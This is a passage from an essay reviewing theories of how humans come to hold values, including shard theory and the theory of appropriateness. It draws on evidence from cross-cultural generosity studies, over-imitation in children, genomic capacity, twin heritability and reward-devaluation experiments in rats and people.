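*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) goes further and tries to explain human behaviour without any reward signal. It starts from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen's idea that people act as if they had answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? People need not ask these questions consciously.

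In the model, a person has a memory, a workspace that holds whatever is relevant at the moment, and a network that predicts what comes next, like a language model. The network's prediction of what the person will do becomes her action:

action ~ p( · | what she perceives, what she recalls)

The symbol ~ means that the model draws the action at random, with more probable actions drawn more often. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she is likely to eat the banana instead. A memory that apples are forbidden would have the same effect here, but it would also influence her whenever she saw apples in future.

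A rule that a person often recalls eventually becomes part of the network that predicts their behavior, and it then works without being recalled. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a vegetarian who sees meat on sale. She does not have to remind herself of her principles, because her network does not predict buying meat.

People in this model still have goals, such as making money or becoming famous. These goals are ideas that come with a role, and no single number measures progress towards them. A man might belong to both a whisky club and a religious group that forbids alcohol. The club's approval influences which whisky he chooses at a tasting, while the religious group's disapproval keeps him from drinking at its meetings. The theory does not require him to compare the two on a common scale.

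The theory predicts context-dependence more directly than Millidge's does, because the situation is one of the inputs to every decision. Leibo and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, in which a good guest treats food and diaries differently. Martha stays overnight with an old friend. In the morning she helps herself to food from the refrigerator, but it never occurs to her to read the diaries on the bedroom shelf, even though they would interest her and she would probably not get caught.

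Leibo and colleagues also argue that behaviour can shape preferences, reversing the usual order. For example, a man who remembers many happy evenings listening to Mongolian folk music concludes that he is the kind of person who likes it, so he chooses it again. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, and not mainly the other way round.

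### Whether the theory forbids anything

Leibo and colleagues accept that reward-based theories can account for the same facts, but argue that their own theory is simpler because both need a network that contains common sense, while a reward-based theory also needs a reward function. They compare reward functions to epicycles, the extra circles that Ptolemy added to the planets' orbits to make his astronomy match observations. They also argue that reward-based theories take preferences as given and need additional mechanisms to explain where they come from.

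They argue that pattern completion can explain any behaviour that a reward-based theory predicts. They imagine giving the network a description of a game in which the goal is to maximise some quantity, r, followed by the question of what a player will do next. A powerful enough network would answer with the move that maximises r.

However, this makes the theory hard to refute. One can explain why Alice obeys the ban on apples by saying her network learned that people like her obey such rules, or why she eats the apple by saying it learned that people like her break rules when they are hungry. For any record of situations and actions, some network would have predicted those actions, so the theory in its most general form rules out no behavior. Reward-based theories in their most general form have the same weakness, since one can always invent a reward function that gives the highest reward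 to whatever a person did.

Removing the reward function does not make the theory simpler if the same information has to go somewhere else. Leibo and colleagues assume a network that already works like one trained on a huge amount of human text, whose writers already had preferences. Their model also allows memories to differ in how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and it lets the heat of a fire discourage people from touching it. Something in the brain must make burns unpleasant, and although it need not be a single number, it has much the same role as reward in other theories.

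Leibo and colleagues concede that pattern completion does not immediately suggest a role for dopamine. This is a disadvantage, because the prediction-error rule describes the behaviour of dopamine cells fairly precisely.

The theory rules out more observations when its extra assumptions are included. For example, Leibo and colleagues assume that a recent experience influences behaviour only if the person can recall it, until repetition makes it part of the network. People who cannot form new memories should therefore keep their old values but have great difficulty acquiring new likes and dislikes. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède reported a case that seems to conflict with this. He hid a pin in his hand and pricked a woman with severe amnesia as they shook hands. She soon forgot the incident but would not shake his hand again. This is only one anecdote. The theory could also accommodate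 it by allowing pain to change the network directly, but that would bring it closer to theories in which reward and punishment shape behaviour.

### Predictive processing and who said it first

Predictive processing, an older and more general theory of the brain, also starts from prediction. In this theory, the brain can reduce a prediction error either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. In active inference, a version developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, preferences are a kind of expectation. A woman's brain "expects" her to be warm, so when she gets cold, she puts on a coat. Likewise, someone who thinks of himself as generous may give money partly because refusing would conflict with what he expects of himself.

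In active inference, the logarithm of the probability an agent assigns to an outcome serves as the reward for that outcome. If the agent considers one outcome twice as probable as another, the first has a reward higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The same rule converts any ordinary list of rewards into probabilities and back. Active inference therefore cannot be used to predict what people will value without an account of where their expectations come from.

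Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that most of shard theory is true but almost none of the true parts are new. In his view, researchers had already described those parts in work on predictive processing and on minds made up of many agents. He thinks most of the new claims are confused, including the claim that the genome cannot refer to learned concepts. He also complains that shard theory's vocabulary makes the earlier research harder to find, though he credits the theory with drawing attention to an important problem.

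Kulveit is right about several parts of shard theory. Minsky and Sotala had already described minds with competing parts, and Kulveit's *Multi-agent Predictive Minds and AI Alignment* (2018) combined this idea with predictive processing. But active inference does not imply shard theory's claim that values trace back to past reinforcement, since an expectation could come from evolution or from watching other people. The claim about reinforcement is also the part of shard theory that conflicts most with learning from culture.

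### Generosity in different societies

If people learn values from their culture, those values should differ between societies even when the choice is the same. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this in 15 small-scale societies using the ultimatum game (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001). One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer, so the first player would offer as little as possible.

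Average offers ranged from 26 percent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Personal characteristics such as age and wealth explained little of the variation. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation to make a living.

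One result fits the theory of appropriateness especially well. When the researchers asked the Orma of Kenya to contribute to a common pool, the players called the experiment the "harambee game", after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools, and contributed generously. They seem to have recognized a familiar kind of situation and acted as people normally do in it.

These differences do not show that people learned their values without reward. A boy in Lamalera sees adults share whale meat, but people probably also praise him when he shares and criticise him when he does not. Every society has both examples to copy and a system of rewards, and the two usually favour the same behaviour.

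Studies of children show when the differences appear. In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, House, Silk and colleagues (2013) tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, from Los Angeles to hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin. In one task, a child chose between one piece of food for each of two children and two pieces for herself. In another, she got one piece either way and chose whether the other child got one too. The researchers repeated both tasks with nobody there to receive the food, to check that children meant to share.

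When children could share without giving anything up, they shared more as they got older, and the pattern was similar in all six societies. When sharing left them with less, they became less generous in every society until middle childhood. The societies then diverged as children moved towards the behaviour of the adults around them. This suggests that culture matters most when a value requires sacrifice. Some differences may appear earlier, however. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, a review, describes a study in which 3- and 5-year-olds from seven cultures divided six or seven items of food between themselves and an experimenter. In four of the seven cultures, the most common choice was to keep everything.

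Children's ideas of fairness are also partly shared across societies and partly local. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. By middle childhood, children in every society would give up a reward rather than receive less than their partner. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did older children also refuse to receive more. Children may therefore need little cultural teaching to object to an unfairly small share, but they seem to need more to object to an unfairly large one.

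A larger study linked children's choices to what adults think is right. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) gave the costly choice to 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies. The other person was anonymous and absent. About 54 percent of American adults shared, compared with 20 percent each among the Shuar in Ecuador and the Hadza in Tanzania. Adults were more likely to share if people in their society generally thought sharing was correct, even after accounting for each person's own opinion. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age 8, and the link became reliable at 9 or 10.

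Before choosing, each child watched a video in which a local adult talked about the options. In six of the societies, the adult told some children that sharing was right and keeping everything was wrong, told others the reverse, and told the rest that both were fine. In the statistical model, a child with a 30 percent chance of sharing after the neutral video would have had about a 65 percent chance after the generous one and a 14 percent chance after the selfish one. Children's responsiveness to the videos developed similarly in all six societies.

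This result is hard for a simple reward theory to explain, because the children had never received a reward for sharing in this game and had to give something up to share. But they may often have received rewards for doing what adults call right. House and colleagues suggest this for the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix. The other player could not thank anyone, but an experimenter set out the tokens, so a child might still have wanted to please an adult. The children also chose immediately after the video, so their choices do not show that it had a lasting effect on what they cared about.

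### Copying pointless actions

Children also copy actions that have no practical use. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed 3- and 4-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. Some of the steps were useless, which was obvious when the box was transparent. With the transparent box, the chimpanzees skipped those steps, but the children usually copied them. Psychologists call this over-imitation.

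Zanna Clay and Claudio Tennie (2018) compared 77 children with 46 bonobos in *Is Overimitation a Uniquely Human Phenomenon?* An experimenter made meaningless hand movements over a small box before opening it to reveal a reward. Most of the children copied the movements, but none of the bonobos did. The reward in the box cannot explain this difference, because both groups could get it without the movements.

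Children may copy useless steps because they mistake them for necessary ones. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil first praised preschool children for pointing out an adult's unnecessary actions. The children still copied unnecessary actions on new objects, even when the experimenters told them not to do anything silly or extra. This makes a wish to please the experimenter a less likely explanation, and suggests that some over-imitation reflects a mistaken belief about how objects work rather than a value.

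Other evidence suggests that children do attach importance to the actions they copy. In a 2012 study by Ben Kenward, preschool children learned a task that included an unnecessary step and then watched a puppet leave that step out. Many objected, and some said the puppet should have done it. These children seem to have regarded the step as part of the right way to do the task.

Over-imitation varies between cultures. In *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu of the Congo Basin* (2015), Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett studied two neighbouring peoples in the Central African Republic. Among participants who got the reward out, 60 percent of Aka children did so in their own way, compared with 15 percent of Ngandu children and 11 percent of Aka adults. Children may therefore have to learn how closely to copy, perhaps partly through reward.

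### Whether imitation needs reward

Shard theorists can reply that approval and belonging are rewarding. A girl who copies her older sister may get a smile, a place in the game or the feeling of being grown up. If Byrnes is right that people have an innate desire for approval, the girl can also get the reward by imagining her sister's reaction. Millidge accepts part of this reply, since he says people usually receive plenty of reinforcement for displaying approved values.

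Reward can also sustain imitation that nobody rewards directly. Donald Baer and James Sherman (1964), in *Reinforcement Control of Generalized Imitation in Young Children*, used a talking puppet that praised children for copying its nods, mouth movements and odd phrases. Some children also began to copy its bar-pressing, though it never praised them for that. They did so less when the puppet stopped praising the other imitations, and more when the praise resumed. They had apparently learned that copying the puppet was generally worthwhile.

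One unrewarded act of copying does not count against shard theory, because the child may already have learned that copying is often rewarded. Imitation in newborns would be better evidence against the theory, because they have had almost no chance to learn this. Some early studies reported that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues. But when Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks, they found no reliable imitation of any of the gestures they tested.

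People can also learn a behaviour without being motivated to do it. In 1965 Albert Bandura showed 66 children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished at the end copied fewer of the attacks than children who saw him rewarded or saw no consequences. When Bandura then offered juice and stickers for each attack they could reproduce, the difference disappeared. The groups had learned about equally well from watching, but the consequences they saw affected what they chose to do.

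A better test would look for a lasting change in what people care about when neither copying nor approval was rewarding. For example, researchers could give some adults a drug that weakens their response to social approval, and others a placebo, while both groups watch strangers treat an unfamiliar practice as important. Weeks later, after the drug had worn off, the researchers would check in private whether participants would give something up for the practice. If both groups cared about it equally, prediction or imitation could create a value without approval as a reward. If the drugged group could describe the practice just as well but cared about it less, they would have learned about it by observation, but their motivation would have depended on reward.

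## How much the genome can specify

Most people are afraid of dying, and genes that produced this fear would probably have spread. But in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argued that no gene could produce it directly. People learn the concept of death, perhaps from a dead pet or a grandparent's funeral, and which brain cells come to represent it depends on each person's experience. To make people afraid whenever they thought of death, genes would have to connect those cells to the ones that produce fear, without any information about where the concept would form.

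Turner calls this obstacle information inaccessibility. He compares it to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. Before training, she cannot write code that reads off how many trees the system believes there are, because she does not know how the system will represent them. Turner concludes that the genome likewise cannot specify how to detect thoughts of one's family, of cheating on one's partner or of another person's higher status.

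Under this argument, genes can still influence all of these things indirectly, and reactions to sensory input can be inborn because that input arrives at predictable places. For example, Turner does not object to a circuit that detects cute faces in signals from the retina and produces reward. Byrnes's learned predictors also avoid the obstacle, because learning finds the concept and the predictor's output always goes to the same place.

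### Whether concepts form in predictable places

Turner doubts that the genome could get around the obstacle by specifying where in the brain to find the concept of a person. Edge detectors form in much the same part of the brain in every sighted person, so the concept might form at a predictable distance from those detectors. But he argues that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas and still care about others. A circuit that checked the usual location would miss the concept in their brains.

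Evidence from brain scans weakens this reply. In *Visual Experience Is Not Necessary for the Development of Face-Selectivity in the Lateral Fusiform Gyrus* (2020), Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Feeling the faces activated much the same region that responds to faces when sighted people see them. Genes could therefore connect that whole region to reward circuits and produce a crude liking for faces.

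This would not work for an idea like death, which shares its patch of cortex with many others. In a comment on Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* (2022), Byrnes accepts that most people may store the concept in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps to within a millimetre, but he doubts that they use the same neurons. Some cultures might have two concepts of death where others have one.

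Turner first estimated a less than 4 percent chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. He later estimated the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at about 8 percent, then 3 percent. These are personal judgments, and the results from blind people are a reason to raise the estimates for concepts with a regular place in the brain.

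### The genomic bottleneck

Turner's argument is easy to confuse with one about how much information the genome can hold. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, which means the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) compares this capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. He estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A complete list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* discusses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, but even that total would be about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

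A worm with 302 neurons can have nearly the same wiring in every individual, because its genome has ample room to specify each connection. The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, a mismatch Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, so it has to contain wiring rules instead. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

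However, the bottleneck doesn't prevent the genome from specifying a few connections exactly. Naming both ends of 1,000 connections would take about 74,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes. The genome therefore has room to connect the concept of death to fear, but even a genome of unlimited size couldn't identify in advance which cells will come to represent that concept.

The genome's limited capacity also does not show that values must come mostly from experience. The LessWrong post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* puts the length of a description of human values at 100 megabytes or more, and the low end of that range would fit in the genome. It is unrealistic to suppose that the genome stores such a description, since much of it has other functions or none, but comparing the sizes alone does not rule this out.

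Zador himself uses the bottleneck to argue that most animal behaviour is innate, whereas shard theory emphasises learning. His best example is the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He acknowledges that humans are unusual because they spend so long learning.

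### Simulations of the bottleneck

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a small "genome" can encode useful abilities in a large artificial network. The researchers trained this network to recognise handwritten digits, and trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to generate the large one's connections. The small network received labels for two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them.

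The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973, about 322 times fewer. A generated network recognised 94 percent of digits without any training of its own, compared with 98 percent for a fully trained network and 10 percent for guessing. In a simple video game, networks generated with about 3,500-fold compression played almost perfectly from the start.

These innate abilities did not always help with new tasks. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a randomly initialised one, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits. With photographs, the generated networks started better but improved at the same rate as randomly initialised ones.

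Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built a network from copies of one module and used a small generator to set the connections between them. The network had to remember sequences of binary digits. As the sequences grew longer, the generator needed hardly any more adjustable numbers, whereas training the connections directly required a new set for each module. This suggests how a genome could extend an existing circuit with little extra information.

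The simulations make Zador's solution to the capacity problem more plausible, although their compression is far short of 600,000-fold. They also rely on methods unavailable to real evolution. For example, Shuvaev and colleagues copied what each large network had learned back into its genome. The simulations don't address Turner's problem either. In the digit task, the pixels enter and the answers come out at fixed places, so the small network never has to find a concept that the large one formed through experience.

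### Newborns and faces

Newborns' interest in faces can seem to require an innate concept of faces. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists the recognition of face-like objects in the womb among abilities that seem to be hard-coded.

A much cruder detector could explain newborns' preference for faces. In *Can a Nonspecific Bias Toward Top-Heavy Patterns Explain Newborns' Face Preference?* (2004), Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues showed newborns photographs of real and altered faces. The babies preferred a normal face to one with its features upside down, but not to a scrambled one that also had more features in its upper half. A tendency to look at top-heavy patterns would be enough to direct a baby's attention to faces, and the baby could then learn what faces look like.

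Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces have produced conflicting results. Zador cites research in which such monkeys preferred faces the first time they saw them. But in *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation* (2017), Michael Arcaro and colleagues found that face-deprived monkeys looked more at hands than at faces and did not develop the usual brain regions for faces. Neither result requires an innate concept of a face, and whatever monkeys do inherit seems to need experience to develop normally.

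### Monkeys and snakes

Monkeys caught in the wild are often terrified of snakes, while monkeys raised in laboratories usually are not. In *Selective Associations in the Observational Conditioning of Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* (1990), Michael Cook and Susan Mineka studied how monkeys acquire this fear. They edited videotapes so that a frightened monkey appeared to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Some monkeys watched tapes in which the monkey seemed to fear the snake but stay calm around the flowers, and others watched the reverse.

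The researchers then tested the viewers' fear, partly by timing how long they took to reach past an object for food. Monkeys that had seen another monkey fear the snake became afraid of snakes but not of flowers. Those that had seen another monkey fear the flowers became afraid of neither. In a 1989 study with similar films, Cook and Mineka found that monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit, so the bias is not limited to snakes.

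If monkeys were born with a concept of a snake that was connected to fear, they should not need the film. A simpler explanation is that they have a rough detector for certain reptile-like shapes, which makes fear easier to learn when those shapes are present. Quan Van Le and colleagues (2013) found a possible basis for such a detector in the pulvinar, a deep brain region that processes visual information. In two monkeys with no known experience of snakes, many neurons there responded more strongly and quickly to pictures of snakes than to faces, hands or simple shapes.

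A comment on *Heritability five battles*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the bias is only in attention, and that people have more chances to learn that snakes are dangerous because they notice them more. Another of Cook and Mineka's experiments counts against this. When monkeys had to use the videotaped snakes or flowers as cues for food, they learned equally fast with both. The food may have made them look carefully at everything, but the result suggests that snakes are especially easy to associate with fear.

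Turner's argument allows all of these mechanisms, because each needs only a crude test of what the eyes see. The argument is harder to answer for something like being cheated, which has no characteristic appearance. Kulveit suggests that the genome uses signals from inside the body instead. Animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns to predict what those circuits will do. Thinking about an armed stranger can therefore set off an old fear response. Turner agrees that he should have discussed these older circuits, but he asks for evidence that they also respond to abstract ideas.

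### Miller's critique and the evidence from twins

One of Miller's two objections to shard theory in *The heritability of human values* is that Turner misunderstands evolution. Miller argues that genes that happen to build a slightly better brain spread, so evolution doesn't require finding a concept in a finished brain and then encoding it in the genome. If Turner's argument worked, Miller says, it would also show that evolution could not have produced a heart or a retina.

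Pope replies that the argument only limits which mechanisms evolution can use, much as chemistry limits what can happen inside a cell. A heart can develop from cells in predictable positions, but an inborn fear of death would need a connection to neurons whose role depends on what a person later learns. Development has no way to build that connection, so selection can't favour it.

Miller's other objection is that people's values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with genetic differences. The simplest way to estimate it is to compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people:

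heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose identical twins' political views correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. The heritability is then 0.4. Researchers attribute the remaining 0.2 of the identical twins' correlation to the upbringing that twins share. The other 0.4 of the variation comes from experiences they don't share and from measurement error.

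The largest survey of this research is *Meta-Analysis of the Heritability of Human Traits Based on Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), by Tinca Polderman and colleagues. It covers 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, though many pairs appear in more than one study. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005), John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing analysed American twins' political attitudes. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up.

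| Trait | Associated with genes | Associated with shared upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| All traits in the 2015 survey, on average | 49% | 17% |
| Political conservatism | 43% | 22% |
| Religiousness while growing up | 12% | 56% |
| Religiousness in adulthood | 44% | 18% |

Values in the psychologists' sense show a similar pattern. Lauren Keller and colleagues (1992) studied twins raised apart and estimated that genes accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in their work values, such as how much they cared about achievement or comfort. The study included only 43 pairs of twins, so the estimate is very uncertain.

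Twin studies can also overestimate or underestimate heritability. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the estimate will be too high. If parents resemble each other in politics or religion, as spouses often do, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genetic variation, and the estimate will be too low.

### Evidence from DNA

DNA studies can check these estimates. According to *Missing Heritability* (2025), early searches for single genes with large effects on intelligence, depression or crime mostly failed. Researchers now look for hundreds or thousands of variants that might each explain 0.1 percent of the variation or less. For many years, the variants they could measure explained much less of it than twin studies had led them to expect.

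For some traits, whole-genome sequencing has closed much of the gap between the heritability estimated from family relationships and the heritability explained by measured genetic variants. In *Estimation and Mapping of the Missing Heritability of Human Phenotypes* (2025), Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues analysed the genomes of 347,630 people in Britain. The variants they measured accounted for about 88 percent of the family-based estimate, on average across 34 traits and diseases. But most of these traits were physical or medical, and none was a political or moral value.

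Sequencing unrelated people can also make the effects of a child's home look like effects of her genes. A child of highly educated parents inherits their genes and grows up in their home, so a variant can predict how long she stays in school without affecting her brain. Studies of siblings avoid this problem because chance determines which of a parent's variants each child inherits. When Laurence Howe and colleagues (2022) compared siblings, the estimated genetic effects on height were only slightly smaller than in unrelated people, but those on educational attainment were about half as large.

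There is some evidence of this kind for political values. In *Predicting Political Beliefs with Polygenic Scores for Cognitive Performance and Educational Attainment* (2024), Tobias Edwards and colleagues studied more than 300 families, combining many genetic variants associated with test performance and education into scores. Within families, siblings with higher scores tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. Differences between homes cannot easily explain this result. But because the variants are associated with thinking and schooling, they may affect politics only by changing what people learn and whom they meet.

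The heritability of values could therefore be well below the 40 percent or so that twin studies suggest, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

### Why a learned value can be heritable

These findings roughly match Pope's guess that genes explain about half the variation in any trait, and he was surprised that Miller thought they conflicted with shard theory. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, which they can do by changing what people learn.

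Suppose nobody is born liking parties. Each person learns how much to like them by the prediction-error rule, with a step size that shrinks with experience so that her liking equals the average reward from the parties she has attended. Her reward at a party is the sum of her inherited enjoyment of company, the friendliness of her neighbourhood and luck. These vary independently, with invented variances of 4, 1 and 20. Averaging over n parties divides the variance due to luck by n.

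| Parties attended | Variance from genes | Variance from neighbourhood | Variance from luck | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 16% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 78% |

Twin researchers would find the same result. After 20 parties, identical twins raised together would correlate at 5/6, or about 0.83, and fraternal twins at 3/6, or 0.5. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 67 percent. Yet the women's liking for parties is entirely learned from reward. Without that learning, their liking would stay at zero and there would be no inherited differences in it.

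The example also answers one of Miller's main arguments. He thinks that if genes only set up reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates, but the heritability of many traits rises with age. In the example, heritability rises because more experience averages out luck. Byrnes gives a similar explanation in his comment on Miller's essay. He imagines Alice, whose inherited rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. She never meets such ideas as a sheltered child, but she comes across them as an adult and likes them. He adds that inherited rewards can themselves change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

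Genes can also act through other routes. They might affect how fast someone learns, or lead her to choose friends who shape her values. They can even act through other people's reactions. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Illiteracy there would be heritable, because the genes for red hair would predict it, even though those genes have no effect on the ability to read.

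Miller also cites evidence that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex, not just the deeper regions that produce reward. Byrnes replies that inherited large-scale structure is compatible with learning from scratch. An untrained image-recognition network already has layers and a fixed pattern of connections between neighbouring pixels, but it can't recognise a dog before training. Genetic differences in the cortex might likewise affect which patterns people learn easily.

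### What heritability can decide

In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer stresses that heritability is a ratio of variances and describes a trait in a particular population. If the variance between neighbourhoods in the party example were 16 instead of 1, heritability after 20 parties would fall from 67 to 19 percent, even though the women would have the same genes and learn in the same way.

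An inborn trait can also have a heritability near zero. Genes build two eyes in almost everyone, and most people who are missing one lost it through injury or disease, so differences in the number of eyes people have are mostly not genetic. Similarly, if every baby inherited an equally strong liking for sweetness, twin studies would find no heritability for it.

A heritability of 40 percent therefore fits all four accounts of how values arise. On shard theory and Byrnes's account, inherited differences in reward would lead people to learn different values. If people learn values from their culture, genes could affect whom they imitate and which ideas they understand. If each person has a single consistent set of preferences, genes could make those preferences differ between people. The figure is evidence against any theory in which everyone has identical reward circuits and learning abilities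 and values differ only because of experience, but Pope and Turner do not hold such a theory.

The estimates for shared upbringing are more informative. Shared upbringing accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in adults' political and religious views. It should account for more if parents' praise were the main source of adult values, because that would make children raised together resemble each other. Parents may reward their children differently, and friends and partners may matter more later. These estimates also cannot measure the effect of anything everyone in a study shares. If all the twins grew up in a country where people admire honesty, the study could not measure how much growing up there had led them to value it.

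## Laboratory evidence on how people and animals learn what to want

Experiments can separate the effects of past rewards from those of present ones by changing what an outcome is worth after an animal has learned how to get it, as in the example of the rat and the unappealing pellets. Twin studies cannot show whether a woman cares about her friend because of rewards she received years ago or because her brain still finds the thought of his happiness rewarding. Shard theory emphasises the past rewards, while Byrnes also gives inborn circuits a continuing role.

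### Food that has become unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then paired one of the foods with an injection that causes nausea, so that the rats came to dislike it. In the final test, pressing brought no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about its results. Rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the food they had earned by pressing than if they had come to dislike the other food.

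The rats must have connected pressing the lever with a particular food and taken into account how they now felt about that food. Illness alone can't explain the result, because both groups had been ill. A simple link between seeing the lever and pressing it can't explain it either, because the rats were never ill after pressing.

A shard theorist can accept this result. The baby's juice shard starts as a reflex but later favours any plan that she predicts will end in juice. Similarly, the nausea may have acted as a penalty that made the thought of the food unattractive, including when the lever prompted that thought. The experiment therefore counts only against the simplest version of the theory, in which reward only strengthens responses to sights and sounds.

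That version fits behavior after long training better. Adams (1982) found that rats pressed a lever less for spoiled food if they had earned it 100 times, but not if they had earned it 500 times. With enough repetition, the rats seem to have stopped taking the food's current worth into account.

### Why a rat may need to taste the food again

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson (1991) trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar solution and then made them ill once. Only the rats that tasted the sugar again before the test pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, which means learning what an outcome is worth by experiencing it.

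Something similar happens with hunger and thirst. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When these rats were later tested while thirsty, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk sugar water while thirsty before they saw the lever, pressed it much more than they pulled the chain.

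These results support shard theory in one respect, because thirst did not make the rats work for a drink until they had the right experience. But the experience they needed was of drinking. They had never earned a reward by pressing the lever while thirsty, so counting how often reward followed each action would not predict what they did.

Robert Rescorla got a different result in the early 1990s. He made rats ill once after one of two foods, and they then worked less for that food, even though they hadn't tasted it again. The difference may depend on how close the action is to the food. In Balleine and Dickinson's apparatus, rats had to press the lever and then push open a flap to reach the sugar. Illness immediately made them less willing to push the flap, even when they kept pressing the lever.

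Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested this explanation with 16 rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight rats received the nausea injection right after earning sugar, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to link the nausea to the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less than the others, but the two groups performed the opening action equally often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the opening action and had no further effect on the final one.

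A rat's current feelings about sugar affect what it does just before getting sugar, while its earlier actions depend more on what it has learned about sugar's worth. If people are similar, a guest who has eaten too much might still walk to the kitchen for dessert and lose interest only when he sees it.

### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that repetition turns actions into habits in people, as it does in rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days did not.

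de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to show that longer training makes people's actions less flexible. After training, they made one outcome worthless, for example by disconnecting the wires that delivered a shock to one wrist. The last two experiments in the table closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
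|---|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press keys to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press keys for sweets and corn chips | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
| Press keys for sweets and popcorn | 51 | 1 day | 3 days |

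None of the five experiments showed that longer training produced stronger habits. In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74 percentage points on average, and their responses to the signal that still seemed dangerous by 2 points. In the experiment with sweets and corn chips, the gap between how fast people pressed for the wanted and the unwanted food grew by 0.66 presses a second after one day of training and by 0.84 after three days. If anything, the people with more training were more flexible, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

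These failures suggest that people usually consider what an action will achieve now, at least in a simple task they understand. They don't show that people have no habits, because three days is short compared with years of making coffee in the same kitchen, and the participants knew an experimenter was watching.

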